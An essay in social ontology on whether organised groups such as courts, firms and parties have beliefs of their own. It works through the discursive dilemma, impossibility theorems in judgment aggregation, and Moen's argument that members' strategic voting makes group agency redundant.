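# Do groups have mental states of their own? The arguments from explanation and from parsimony

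## What would it mean for a group to have beliefs of its own?

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Robert Rupert takes the ordinary sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" and asks whether the corporation itself literally intends anything. The same question applies to a court that believes a defendant liable, a party that wants lower taxes, or a country that wants to keep its currency. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *attitudes*, meaning mental states directed at a proposition. A *group attitude* would be an attitude that a group holds as one entity, as distinct from the attitudes of its members. Whether any exist is a question in social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what the social world contains.

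The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the most discussed recent defence of group attitudes in their book *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that some groups are agents in their own right. Rupert thinks current evidence gives no reason to believe that groups have such attitudes. Lars Moen, another critic, thinks that group agents don't exist but that talking about them is useful.

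### Shorthand, fiction or literal truth

On the shorthand reading, which List describes and then rejects in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, saying that Microsoft intends to increase its profits is a quick way of saying that its managers, board members or shareholders intend this. The sentence can be true on this reading. Rupert compares it with "The average American family consists of 3.14 persons", which was true, or near enough, at the 2000 census, although no family had 3.14 people in it. Facts about actual families made that sentence true. If facts about employees, and about the documents and machines they use, make the Microsoft sentence true in the same way, its truth is no evidence that Microsoft has an intention of its own.

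On the fiction reading, people speak *as if* the group were an agent because doing so serves some purpose. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) defends this view, known as fictionalism, and takes a list of three purposes from Pettit, who rejects the view. The first is brevity, the reason the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin gave for talking this way. Here the fiction is hard to distinguish from shorthand, and the distinction matters little. The second is authority. For Thomas Hobbes, a group could speak only through a representative, such as a ruler or the majority of an assembly, and treating the representative's words as the group's own gives them weight and legitimacy. The third is theoretical. Scholars of international relations may model Country A as "wanting" to cut its defence budget if it "believes" that Country B will cut too, usually without supposing that either country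 has a mind.

On the literal reading, Microsoft itself has an intention. Rupert holds that a state is the possession of a property by an individual thing, so a group state exists only if the group, taken as one individual, possesses the property. Realists accept the literal reading for some groups. Eliminativists hold that no group has mental states and that good explanations should not posit any. They can explain everyday talk as shorthand or as fiction, depending on the case, so such talk cannot decide the matter. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that realists cannot show that group minds exist by studying the concept of one.

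### What an agent is

One could write a special definition for group agents. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, prefers to define agents in general and then look for groups that fit. The definition comes from *Group Agency*, and Moen adopts it too, so the two sides are at least arguing about the same thing. An agent is a system that has:

- representational states, or "beliefs", which depict its environment as the system takes it to be;
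- motivational states, or "desires", which depict the environment as the system would like it to be;
- a capacity to act on the environment in pursuit of its desires and in line with its beliefs.

In List's example, a person believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and walks to the kitchen. The belief and the desire together explain the walk. In a firm, the counterparts might be a sales forecast that the board has adopted, a profit target, and staff who cut production when the forecast falls short of the target. If the forecast guides the firm's actions as a belief guides a person's, then on this definition it is the firm's belief.

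The three conditions are easy to meet. List concedes that even a thermostat might meet them, with a "belief" about the actual temperature and a "desire" for the target one, but adds that describing it this way gains us little, because a simple mechanical explanation is available. This is quite a large concession, since it means that the three conditions alone do not pick out the interesting cases, and that we must also compare rival explanations to find them.

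The definition still excludes many groups. The shoppers in a supermarket at a given moment have no organisation that could play these roles. People also don't form a group agent merely by acting together. When two friends carry a piano downstairs, each has intentions about the shared task, and those intentions are enough to explain what they do. List says the same of workers on strike. They bring about a joint effect, but only the individual workers are agents. The serious candidates are organised bodies such as firms, courts, universities and states.

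The definition relies on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does in a system, not what it is made of. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) explains that a functionalist can classify an event in a brain and an action by a person inside an organisation as the same kind of state, provided that each does the same job in its own system. If every type of mental event had to be a type of brain event, groups could not have mental states. Realists add a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett for when a system counts as an agent. Someone facing a chess computer could try to predict its next move from its circuits and the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from what its makers designed it to do (the design stance). It is usually far easier to assume that the machine knows the rules and wants to win, and to work out what a rational player would do.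 Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, and he counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from it as an intentional system.

Realists say that firms and states pass this test. Roth finds it awkward that List and Pettit borrow it from Dennett, because Dennett treats such descriptions as tools for prediction, whereas List and Pettit hold that group agents really exist. List's later position is more cautious. According to Moen, he now takes success with the intentional stance as a good indication of agency, but no longer as what agency consists in.

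### Why both sides leave consciousness out

The definition does not refer to experience. List distinguishes two senses of consciousness. Awareness is having information and being able to use and report it, and List sees no difficulty in saying that the FBI is aware of some fact in an investigation. A thing is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing. List argues, tentatively and on the basis of a disputed theory of consciousness, that groups lack phenomenal consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel, by contrast, has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Realists about group attitudes do not have to take a side, since a functionalist belief does not require a feeling. They also have a motive not to. Deborah Tollefsen, another realist, observes that a notion of agency that required consciousness would exclude groups from the start.

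Rupert also sets experience aside, but with the opposite motive. If having a mind requires experience, the case against group minds might be so easy to make that nobody would learn much from it. Many of Rupert's opponents also take a deflationary view of experience, so relying on it would be unfair to them. And Rupert regards cognitive science as the rightful successor to everyday talk about minds, so he asks whether groups have *cognitive states*, meaning states that contribute in a distinctive way to producing intelligent behaviour, conscious or not. If groups have no cognitive states, they probably have no mental states of any kind, because it is plausible that anything with mental states has cognitive states.

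### Nothing but organised people

Both camps accept that a group consists only of its people and the way they organise themselves. Moen calls this the sensible part of the realists' view, and List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. The technical term for a group's dependence on these things is *supervenience*. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels because it cannot change unless some pixel changes. Likewise, facts about a group supervene on facts about its members if the group could not have been different without some difference in the members, their interactions, or the rules and materials they work with.

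This leaves open *how* the group's judgments depend on the members' judgments. Take a single proposition, *q*. The natural guess is that the group's judgment on *q* depends on what each member thinks about *q*, for instance by majority. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a rational group cannot in general work like this, because the majority views of perfectly consistent people can contradict one another when the propositions are logically connected. The dependence has to be "setwise" and not "proposition-wise", as the abstract of the 2010 reprint of *Group agency and supervenience* puts it. Write J₁(*q*) for the first member's judgment on *q*, and J₁ for that member's judgments on everything under discussion. The natural guess is then

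J(*q*) = f(J₁(*q*), …, Jₙ(*q*)),

whereas the setwise view is

J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ),

where J is the group's whole set of judgments and F is the procedure that produces it. The members' judgments and the procedure together still fix everything the group judges. What disappears is any guarantee that the group's view on *q* reflects the members' views on *q*.

List and Pettit use this gap to distinguish two kinds of realism. *Redundant* realism is the view that group agents exist but that anything said about them could be said just as well about individuals. The clearest case is a dictatorship, where the regime wants war because the dictator does, and mentioning the regime's desire adds nothing. Pettit reads Hobbes as a redundant realist, since Hobbes's groups speak with the voice of whoever represents them. *Non-redundant* realism is the view that some groups are agents and that facts about them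 cannot readily be restated as facts about their members. List and Pettit defend this second view, and from here on "group realism" without a qualifier refers to it.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) divides List and Pettit's position into two claims. The first is that facts about group agents are not "readily reducible" to facts about individuals. The second is that facts about the group depend on facts about its members so holistically that nobody can predict them from those facts. The paper argues that neither claim follows from List and Pettit's evidence, which is that groups must often believe what few members believe, and that a group's belief in one proposition often depends on members' attitudes to others.

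The objection looks right, at least against the claim about prediction. If a group votes by a fixed procedure, anyone who knows F and every member's judgments can calculate the group's judgment. The claim survives only if it means that one cannot predict the group's judgment from members' views on the *same* proposition, or cannot do so without a lot of work. The claim about reduction similarly depends on the word "readily". A realist who relies on that word must show that the restatement in terms of members is a worse explanation, not merely a longer one.

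### One premise, two arguments

The main disputants agree that the case for group attitudes depends on whether they help explain things. Rupert's guiding principle is: "If a group has mental states, those states must do causal-explanatory work." List appeals to the naturalistic ontological attitude, the policy of consulting the best scientific theories of a domain to find out what exists in it. For example, physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, which is a reason to think that both are real. Moen starts from *parsimony*, here the rule that one should ascribe no more mentality to a system than is necessary to understand its behaviour, and points out that List and Pettit accept the rule too.

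List's argument for realism, with a last step that brings it from agency to attitudes, runs as follows.

1. For certain organised groups, nobody can make sense of the group's behaviour without treating the group as an agent.
2. If ascribing a property to something is indispensable for explaining its behaviour, that is a provisional justification for believing that it has the property.
3. So there is a provisional justification for believing that these groups are agents.
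4. Agents, by definition, have beliefs and desires. So there is a provisional justification for believing that these groups have attitudes of their own.

The argument from parsimony, in a form close to Rupert's, reaches the opposite conclusion.

1. If nobody can establish that group attitudes do distinctive explanatory work, and there is no independent reason to believe in them, one should tentatively conclude that they do not exist.
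2. Members' attitudes and interactions, with the rules and materials they use, already explain what groups do.
3. There is no independent reason to believe in group attitudes.
4. So one should tentatively conclude that group attitudes do not exist.

List and Rupert rely on different parts of the shared premise. List needs the claim that explanatory work is enough to justify provisional belief in group mental states, while Rupert needs the claim that without such work, or some other evidence, the belief is unjustified. A person could accept both claims and still not know whether Microsoft has intentions. List and Rupert also differ slightly on what counts as explanatory work. Rupert requires group states to cause something that the members' states do not already cause. List asks whether social scientists can do without ascribing such states to groups, which is a question about theories. A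 group attitude might pass List's test and fail Rupert's if economists needed to model firms as agents even though every event inside a firm could be completely explained in terms of its employees.

Both arguments are rightly hedged. List allows that the best theories may change, and Rupert says the matter is empirical. Roth thinks the hedge weakens the realist's case more. Inferring that something exists because a theory posits it is only as sound as the theory, and social science has nothing like a well-established physical theory without serious rivals. Many social scientists already explain events through individuals pursuing their own ends. Someone who finds group minds incredible can reverse List's argument and conclude that they were never indispensable.

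Roth suggests that Pettit may not need the explanatory premise. Members of a party that must settle on a policy cannot achieve what they joined it to achieve unless they keep its commitments consistent. They therefore need the party to be rational, whether or not an outside observer needs to treat it as rational to predict what it does. This argument for realism doesn't depend on how social science turns out, but it also doesn't show that a consistent group has a mind. Roth warns that if an ascription to the party only sums up what its members think, counting the party as a further thinker counts the same attitudes twice.

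## Can a group hold a judgment that its members reject?

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's attitudes is always shorthand for the attitudes of its members. To call the working class determined, for example, is to say that all or most workers are determined. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, answers with a voting puzzle in which a group reaches a judgment that most of its members reject, or, in one version, that all of them reject.

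### A court that contradicts itself

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the puzzle in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if a valid contract existed (*p*) and the defendant breached it (*q*). Judge A accepts *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", B accepts only *p*, and C accepts only *q*. Each judge's views are consistent.

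| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority vote on each | yes | yes | **no** |
| Premise-based procedure | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Conclusion-based procedure | open | open | **no** |

If the court votes on each proposition separately, it holds that there was a contract (*p*), that the defendant breached it (*q*), and that *p* and *q* are not both true. No judge holds this inconsistent set of beliefs. The inconsistency arises because the majority for *p* (A and B) and the majority for *q* (A and C) have only A in common.

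The *premise-based procedure* avoids the contradiction by having the judges vote only on *p* and *q* and deducing the rest. The defendant is then liable, although two of the three judges think otherwise. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the judges vote only on "*p* and *q*", and the defendant goes free. The court then can't keep both premises, and the vote doesn't settle which one to drop. A committee that has to give reasons for its decisions would need a further rule for choosing between them.

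A *distance-based procedure* looks for the consistent set of judgments that departs least from the members' own. It counts one point each time a judge disagrees with the set about a proposition. Accepting everything scores 4 points, two for B and two for C. B's set and C's set also score 4 each, while rejecting everything scores 5, so the procedure needs a tie-break here. Moen (2021) says in *Eliminating Group Agency* that the procedure favors the premises in a case with the same structure, but on this way of counting that case is also a tie.

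Pettit calls the court's choice a *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can ensure that it is consistent but sometimes overrule them.

### How unusual is the case?

Each judge has four consistent sets of judgments to choose from: both premises, only *p*, only *q*, or neither. Three judges can therefore produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 *profiles*, or full lists of who judges what. A majority accepts *p* in half of the profiles and, independently, *q* in half, so the premise-based procedure accepts the conclusion in 16. In 10 of these, at least two judges accept the conclusion themselves. In the other 6, only one judge does, while another accepts only *p* and the third accepts only *q*. These six are one case, since they differ only in which judge holds which set of judgments.

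So the procedure overrules the majority in 6 of the 64 profiles, about 9%, but those 6 make up more than a third of the profiles in which it accepts the conclusion. It never overrules a majority that accepts the conclusion, because anyone who accepts "*p* and *q*" accepts each premise. It can do so, however, when either premise alone is enough for the conclusion. In another of Pettit's examples, a court must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge believes only the first, another only the second, and the third neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but two of the three judges reject each ground, so the premise-based procedure refuses it.

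A count of profiles doesn't measure how often they occur in real groups. If each member accepts each premise with probability *r*, independently of everything else, the chance of the contract case is 6*r*⁴(1 − *r*)², which peaks at about 13% when *r* is two-thirds. Real colleagues hear the same evidence and talk to one another, which will usually bring their views closer together and make the case rarer. The count also assumes that members vote as they think, and someone who cares mainly about the verdict might not.

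Once a group has accepted a conclusion, a majority of its members is more likely to reject it if it depends on more premises. In Pettit's best-known example, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Worker A doubts that the protection would work, B doubts that the danger is serious, and C thinks the loss of pay would be unbearable. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure commits the company to giving up the pay rise, even though every worker opposes this.

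With only two premises, a group of three can't accept a conclusion that all its members reject, since any two majorities share a member, who would accept the conclusion. With three premises there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 profiles, and the premise-based procedure accepts the conclusion in 64. All members reject it in 6 of those, and a majority rejects it in 42, or about two-thirds, compared with 6 in 16 when there are two premises. A group that uses long lists of conditions, as many promotions committees do, is therefore more exposed to conflicts between the procedure and its members' judgments than a court with a two-part test.

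The pay case is a counterexample to Quinton's view, at least as a general account. If the company judges that it should make the sacrifice, that judgment doesn't summarise what the members judge, because none of them holds it.

### Why not just take a vote?

Quinton might reply that the company should not hold a judgment its members unanimously reject, and that it should use the conclusion-based procedure. Few groups vote on their premises one at a time anyway. Pettit answers that premises accumulate whether or not anyone plans it. Suppose a party votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending, and in September considers raising its other spending too. One member wants to spend more on defence and less on everything else, another wants the reverse, and the third would raise taxes to pay for both increases. Each member's budget adds up, but the majority in September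 favours spending that the party's earlier votes leave no money for.

Pettit argues that a party that did this regularly would become a laughing-stock, and that a party that avoided the problem every time by dropping an earlier commitment would be no more credible. Groups with a purpose must therefore let some past judgments determine new ones, even when the current majority disagrees. Pettit calls this *collectivizing reason*. Groups do face pressure to be consistent, but perhaps less than the argument needs. Some parties have promised lower taxes and higher spending in the same manifesto and still won elections, and Pettit allows that groups may sometimes live with an inconsistency.

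List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that no voting rule lets the group avoid the choice, given a few conditions that majority voting might lead one to expect. For a group of at least two people and an agenda that includes at least *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*", and the negation of "*p* and *q*", no procedure satisfies all of the following conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every profile of complete, consistent individual judgments.
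- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgments are complete, so that it accepts each proposition or its negation. They are also consistent, and they include whatever follows from them.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

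(The 2002 paper lists three conditions and builds collective rationality into the kind of output it asks for. In their 2011 book List and Pettit count it as a fourth.)

The three judges are enough to show how the proof works. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat propositions with equal support alike. In the contract case, *p*, *q* and "not both" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "*p* and *q*", the only alternative to "not both". But *p* follows from "*p* and *q*", and the court has not accepted *p*. For a larger odd number of judges, one adds pairs in which one judge accepts both premises and the other rejects both, which keeps support for the three propositions equal. For an even number,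 equal support for "*p* and *q*" and for its negation is enough, since the court must then accept both or neither.

This proof does not assume majority voting, so it also applies to two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even minority rule. A group must therefore give up one of the conditions.

### Which condition to give up

A group could drop universal domain and hope that its members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand on one side of all the opponents. In an odd-sized group with such an order, majority voting reproduces the judgments of the middle member. Because that member's judgments are consistent, the group's are too. Discussion might bring members closer to such an order, but Moen reports that List and Pettit see no good reason to expect it even in a panel of experts.

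Giving up completeness means allowing the group to have no view on some propositions. Suppose there are *k* propositions to decide, counting a proposition and its negation as one, and the group accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The result is always consistent. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members oppose each accepted proposition, so the opponents of all the accepted propositions together can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything that the group accepts, and that member is consistent. But the rule can prevent the group from deciding anything. Our three judges have three propositions to decide, so accepting any of them would take more than two-thirds of the judges, which means all three. As a group, they would have no view about the contract, the breach or the liability.

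A group could also give up anonymity and let one person decide. List and Pettit reject this because it is undemocratic and because the group would lose the information that its other members have.

List and Pettit prefer to relax the remaining condition, systematicity. The premise-based procedure does this by having the group vote on some propositions and deduce others. Every member's vote still counts equally, the procedure accepts any profile, and the group can normally reach a complete and consistent view. They also like that a group run this way visibly behaves like something that acts on reasons. They concede that there is no independent criterion for what counts as a premise. People may disagree about whether to settle *p* and *q* first or "*p* and *q*" first, and as the contract case showed, the choice can decide the verdict.

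Which condition is relaxed also matters for realism. If one person decides, or if the middle member's view always wins, the group's judgments are some member's judgments, and realism about the group looks redundant. But relaxing systematicity can leave a group with a set of judgments that matches no member's, as in the pay case.

Pettit favours a method that doesn't require groups to fix their priorities in advance. When members find that their votes have produced a contradiction, they discuss it and vote again. List and Pettit think of the members in such a discussion as parts of a group mind that is reflecting on its own attitudes. Moen sees only individuals bargaining, and classifies any group agency that results as redundant. Moen's view is more convincing, because the members decide which judgment to give up. A procedure that overrules members by a fixed rule is more likely to give the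 group a mind of its own, if any procedure does.

### What "holistic" means here

Relaxing systematicity gives the setwise dependence that List and Pettit argue for, as a small change to the contract case shows. If A and B judge as before but C accepts only *p*, A still accepts "*p* and *q*", and B and C still reject it. But only A now accepts *q*, so the premise-based court changes its verdict from liable to not liable. The same individual judgments on the conclusion can therefore accompany opposite group judgments on it. Of the nine profiles in which only A accepts the conclusion, the court accepts it in two and rejects it in seven.

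So the court's judgment on liability is not a function of the judges' views on liability alone, and this is all that "holistic" means here. Write *p*₁ = 1 if the first judge accepts *p* and *p*₁ = 0 otherwise, and so on for the rest. The court accepts "*p* and *q*" exactly when

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ ≥ 2 and *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ ≥ 2.

A clerk could therefore work out the verdict from six ones and zeros. List and Pettit can accept this, since they want group agency to be free of mystery, but it means that the step from holism to irreducibility needs a separate argument.

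The step is not safe in general. A decathlete can win the competition without winning any single event. The final ranking depends on all ten results and the scoring tables, and different tables could produce a different winner from the same performances, yet a decathlon has no mental states. Pettit does not rely on this step. He counts a group as a subject because it forms, revises and acts on its judgments as a rational subject would. He uses the dilemma only to answer the worry about double counting.

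### Does irreducibility follow?

In *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, Kurt Sylvan argues that the step from the dilemma to irreducibility is invalid because members can have attitudes to a proposition other than personal belief. A worker who thinks the pay sacrifice is a mistake may still go along with it as the company's position, defend it to a new colleague and plan next month's spending around it. Suppose that a group believes something just when enough of its members have some such weaker attitude to it. The group's belief would then depend on members' attitudes to *that very proposition*, even if none of them believed it. Sylvan develops a toy theory of this kind and points out that List and Pettit never discuss such theories, although they are popular in the literature on joint belief and would explain why groups believe things that their members do not.

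Sylvan doesn't need the toy theory to be true, because describing a way for the premise to hold and the conclusion to fail is enough to show that an inference is invalid.

The impossibility theorem suggests an answer on List and Pettit's behalf, because weaker attitudes need combining too. If members could go along with any complete and consistent set of propositions, a rule that turned their acceptances into group judgments, one proposition at a time and in the same way each time, would fail just as majority voting does. Sylvan's neat dependence is safe only if the members mostly go along with the same things. In the pay case they do so because the premise-based procedure has already produced a result for them to go along with. Their acceptance comes after the company's decision, so it can't have caused the decision.

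This explains well what *causes* the company's judgment, but Sylvan is asking what the judgment *consists in*. The vote might cause the workers to go along with the sacrifice, and the company's judgment might consist entirely in their going along with it. On either account, every fact in the story is about the workers and the rule they follow.

Another argument for irreducibility appeals to the rule by which a group forms its judgments. List and Pettit observe that two groups whose members have identical attitudes can reach different judgments. With judges A, B and C, a court finds the defendant liable if it uses the premise-based procedure but not if it uses the conclusion-based one. Moen quotes Tollefsen's conclusion from such cases, that we must "accept the adequacy of macro-level explanations" that cite the intentional states of groups. But the two courts differ in their rules, and critics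 who explain what groups do in terms of their members could always cite the rules those members follow. The example shows only that members' attitudes alone don't determine what the group judges.

So a fairly modest kind of irreducibility survives. One can't translate "the court judges the defendant liable" into a statement about how many judges think the defendant liable, or into any statement about the judges' opinions that leaves out the court's procedure. A realist can also point out that one can calculate the verdict from the profile, but not the profile from the verdict. Sixteen different profiles lead to a finding of liability, and a bailiff enforcing the finding doesn't need to know which of them occurred. Whether this makes the court's judgment a better explanation of what happens next depends on invariance, which one can't determine from the voting tables.

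### What consistency costs the members

Roth distinguishes two arguments for group minds, an explanatory one based on what social scientists need and a practical one based on what members need. The dilemma supports the explanatory argument more than the practical one. In Roth's example, three colleagues travelling to a conference in Chicago must decide whether to take the train from the airport. They will take it if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. As in the pay case, each of them rejects a different one of these conditions, so under the premise-based procedure all three take a train that none of them wanted to take. One of them, A, thinks the train is too slow and boards it against A's own judgment, so the procedure that makes the group consistent seems to make A less consistent.

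A social scientist can accept that. People are often inconsistent, and a theory can explain what the three travellers do by treating them as one rational agent without assuming that each of them is rational. The trade-off between rational groups and rational members therefore doesn't defeat the explanatory argument. But the argument still depends on such a theory, and Roth complains that Pettit never says which theory it is.

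The practical argument is harder to defend. It requires somebody who, in thinking about what to do, sees that the group must be consistent. If that somebody is the group, the argument is circular. If it is A, then A must be reasoning well, since A's reasoning is supposed to convince us. We can make A rational by supposing that A wants the three of them to stick to what they decide. But then A's own intention explains why A gets on the train, and there is no longer a gap between member and group that could be evidence of a second mind.

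Pettit could reply that A's intention is to do *what the group has decided*, so the group's decision still figures in the explanation. It does, but as something A has in mind, which isn't enough to make it a state of the group's mind. A has to know how the votes came out and what the three had agreed to do with the result, but doesn't have to suppose that anyone on the platform wanted to take the train.

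## Does strategic behaviour by members make group attitudes redundant?

The discussion so far has assumed that the judges vote according to their beliefs. In *Redundant Group Agency*, *Eliminating Group Agency* and *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen considers what happens when they vote strategically instead. Moen grants that a group may have to overrule its members to stay consistent, but denies that the group then forms its own judgement, because members who know the procedure can use it to get the result they want.

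In the contract case, B accepts only that there was a contract (*p*), and C accepts only that the defendant breached it (*q*). If everyone votes honestly on the premises, the defendant is found liable. Suppose, however, that B cares more about the verdict than about whether there was a contract, and votes against *p* as well as *q*.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A votes | yes | yes | – |
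| Judge B votes | **no** (believes yes) | no | – |
| Judge C votes | no | yes | – |
| Court | no | yes | **no** (deduced) |

One dishonest vote has reversed the verdict. Members like B, who care most about the conclusion, have *outcome-oriented* preferences. Members who care most about the premises have *reason-oriented* preferences. They have no motive to lie under this procedure, because a vote on a premise counts only towards that premise.

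Moen considers a tenure committee with the same structure, in which a candidate deserves tenure if and only if they are good at both research and teaching. If B and C are outcome-oriented, the committee refuses tenure whether it uses the premise-based, conclusion-based or distance-based procedure. If they are reason-oriented, it grants tenure under all three. Under the conclusion-based procedure, for example, a reason-oriented B votes for tenure, despite thinking it undeserved, so that the committee will endorse the candidate's research. Moen concludes that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine what the group judges.

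Whoever sets the agenda has power too. If B chairs the court and puts only "*p* and *q*" to the vote, the defendant goes free, but if B puts *p* and *q* to the vote separately and everyone votes honestly, the defendant is liable. Moen says we can understand the outcome as the chair's doing "whichever way it goes", since B cared about the verdict in the first case and about the contract in the second. But if we infer what B wanted from what the court decided, B's wants will fit any decision. To explain the verdict, we would need separate evidence of what B wanted, such as B's letters or earlier votes.

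### Can a group prevent manipulation?

Moen holds that members can almost always manipulate a procedure, and relies on two theorems. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that, unless one voter is a dictator, a voting rule that always picks one winner from three or more options that could each win can be manipulated, meaning that in some situation a voter will do better by misreporting a preference.

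List and the economist Franz Dietrich extended this to judgments. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. A member has an opportunity if the group disagrees with the member about some proposition when the member votes honestly, but would agree if the member voted differently. Whether the member has an incentive depends on what the member wants. They prove that a procedure which accepts every profile offers no opportunities if and only if it meets two conditions:

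- *Independence*: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition.
- *Monotonicity*: extra support for a proposition never makes the group drop it.

The conclusion-based procedure meets both but leaves the premises undecided. The premise-based procedure violates independence, because the verdict depends on votes about other things.

Dietrich and List then show that on many agendas only a dictatorship can rule out manipulation while always producing complete, consistent judgments and letting each proposition be accepted on some profile and rejected on another. These agendas are *path-connected*, which means, roughly, that a chain of entailments leads from any proposition on the agenda to any other. The result doesn't hold for every agenda of logically connected propositions, though Moen reports it as if it did. Dietrich and List exempt the agenda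 of *p*, *q* and "if *p* then *q*", which is the one Moen uses in *Groups as fictional agents*.

The theorem also does not cover an agenda made up only of *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and their negations. The court could accept each of the three propositions only when every judge accepts it, and accept its negation otherwise. Its judgments would always be complete, and they would be consistent because judges who all accept *p* and all accept *q* also all accept the conjunction. No judge could bring the court closer to their own view on any proposition by lying about that proposition or the others. But one sceptical judge could block any finding. The theorem covers the tenure committee only because that committee's agenda includes the link between the two premises and tenure.

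Manipulation can therefore be avoided on some agendas, but only by giving something up. This does little to weaken Moen's argument, since the premise-based procedure that List and Pettit favour is manipulable anyway. A member may still fail to spot the opportunity. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that finding out whether a member can manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, so there is no known method that is fast on every large agenda. But a judge facing only two premises can work it out easily.

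### Do preferences fix the outcome?

Moen's conclusion that preferences matter and procedures don't is too strong even for the tenure committee. Suppose B cares most that the committee endorses the candidate's research, while C cares most that it refuses tenure. Under the premise-based procedure, B votes honestly, for the research and against the teaching, and C votes against both. A majority then accepts the research but not the teaching, so the committee refuses tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, B joins A in voting for tenure, for the reason Moen gives, and the committee grants it. Changing the procedure therefore changes the decision, even with the same people and preferences. Moen discusses committees with mixed preferences, but only to argue that their judgments will be consistent.

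A judge's best vote can also depend on how the others are expected to vote. In the court, a judge who cares *only* about avoiding liability can vote against both premises, which, as Dietrich and List note, is never worse than voting honestly and sometimes better. But if B and C also care a little about the premises, each would prefer that the other lie. If C votes against *q*, B can vote honestly and the court will adopt exactly B's view: a contract, no breach, no liability. If C votes honestly, B does better by lying.

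Suppose the two judges who oppose liability each lose 1 from a wrong verdict and *k*, which is less than 1, from a wrong judgment on a premise. In two stable outcomes, exactly one of them lies, and which one lies determines whether the court denies the contract or the breach. In a third, each lies with probability 1 − *k*. The court then finds the defendant liable only if both are honest, which has probability *k*². With *k* = ½, this happens a quarter of the time, even though the two are a majority of the three judges and both know it.

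When members act strategically, we can explain what the group does without positing a group mind, but the explanation has to cite what members want, what they expect of one another and which procedure they are using.

### The problem with "if"

In *Groups as fictional agents*, the outcome-oriented members B and C reject *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and *q*, and so does their group. This is a contradiction in classical logic, where "if" is the *material conditional*, which is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. Anyone who rejects "if *p* then *q*" is therefore committed to *p* and can't consistently reject it.

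B and C could still vote consistently and keep the group from having to accept *q*, but they would have to coordinate. B starts by accepting *p* and rejecting the conditional, and C does the reverse. If B copies C's vote, only A supports *p*, and the group no longer has to accept *q*. C could copy B's vote to the same effect. But if both switch, the totals stay the same, and the premise-based procedure still makes the group accept *q*. So knowing what B and C want doesn't tell us whether they will manage to coordinate.

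Another solution is to read "if" differently. Dietrich (2010), in *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, imagines the board of a central bank discussing whether growth will pick up, whether inflation will pick up, and whether inflation will pick up if growth does. A board member who denies the last of these is making a claim about what growth would bring, and needn't expect growth. On this *subjunctive* reading, one can consistently reject all three, as Moen's members do.

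This rescue creates a problem for both sides. Dietrich shows that on the subjunctive reading a group can vote on each proposition separately and never contradict itself, if it sets the right thresholds. The board could require a three-quarters majority for the growth forecast and for the conditional, and a simple majority for the inflation forecast. On a board of three, a three-quarters majority requires every member, so whenever the board accepts the growth forecast and the conditional, every member accepts that inflation will rise. This rule satisfies independence and monotonicity, so members cannot manipulate it. Moen can therefore no longer claim that members can always manipulate the group, and List and Pettit can no longer use the board as a case in which a group had to settle one question by looking at its answers to others.

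It is simpler for Moen to drop "if" altogether. A judge can reject *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*" without contradiction, and the contract case already shows how one vote against *p* changes the verdict.

### A party that denies what all its members believe

Strategic voting can also lead a group to a judgment that every member thinks is false. List and Pettit require a group agent to form generally true beliefs, and they describe members as its "eyes and ears", but Moen replies that members may lie.

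In the first version of the example, from *Redundant Group Agency*, a party with three members, A, B and C, votes on whether greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming and on whether, if they do, the party should support policies to cut them. All three members believe that emissions cause warming. B and C don't want the policies, so they reject the second proposition. To make sure the party doesn't support the policies, they also vote against the first. The party therefore denies something that all its members believe. Moen says that we can't make sense of this by treating the party as an agent, since the evidence was plain, but that it makes perfect sense once we know what B and C wanted.

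But B and C had no need to lie. Their honest votes would have defeated the conditional two to one, and the policy with it. B's lie could make a difference only if C voted for the conditional and against the science, and C would have no reason to vote that way unless C really doubted the science. So B has a reason to lie only if B suspects that C doubts what the example says is obvious to everyone.

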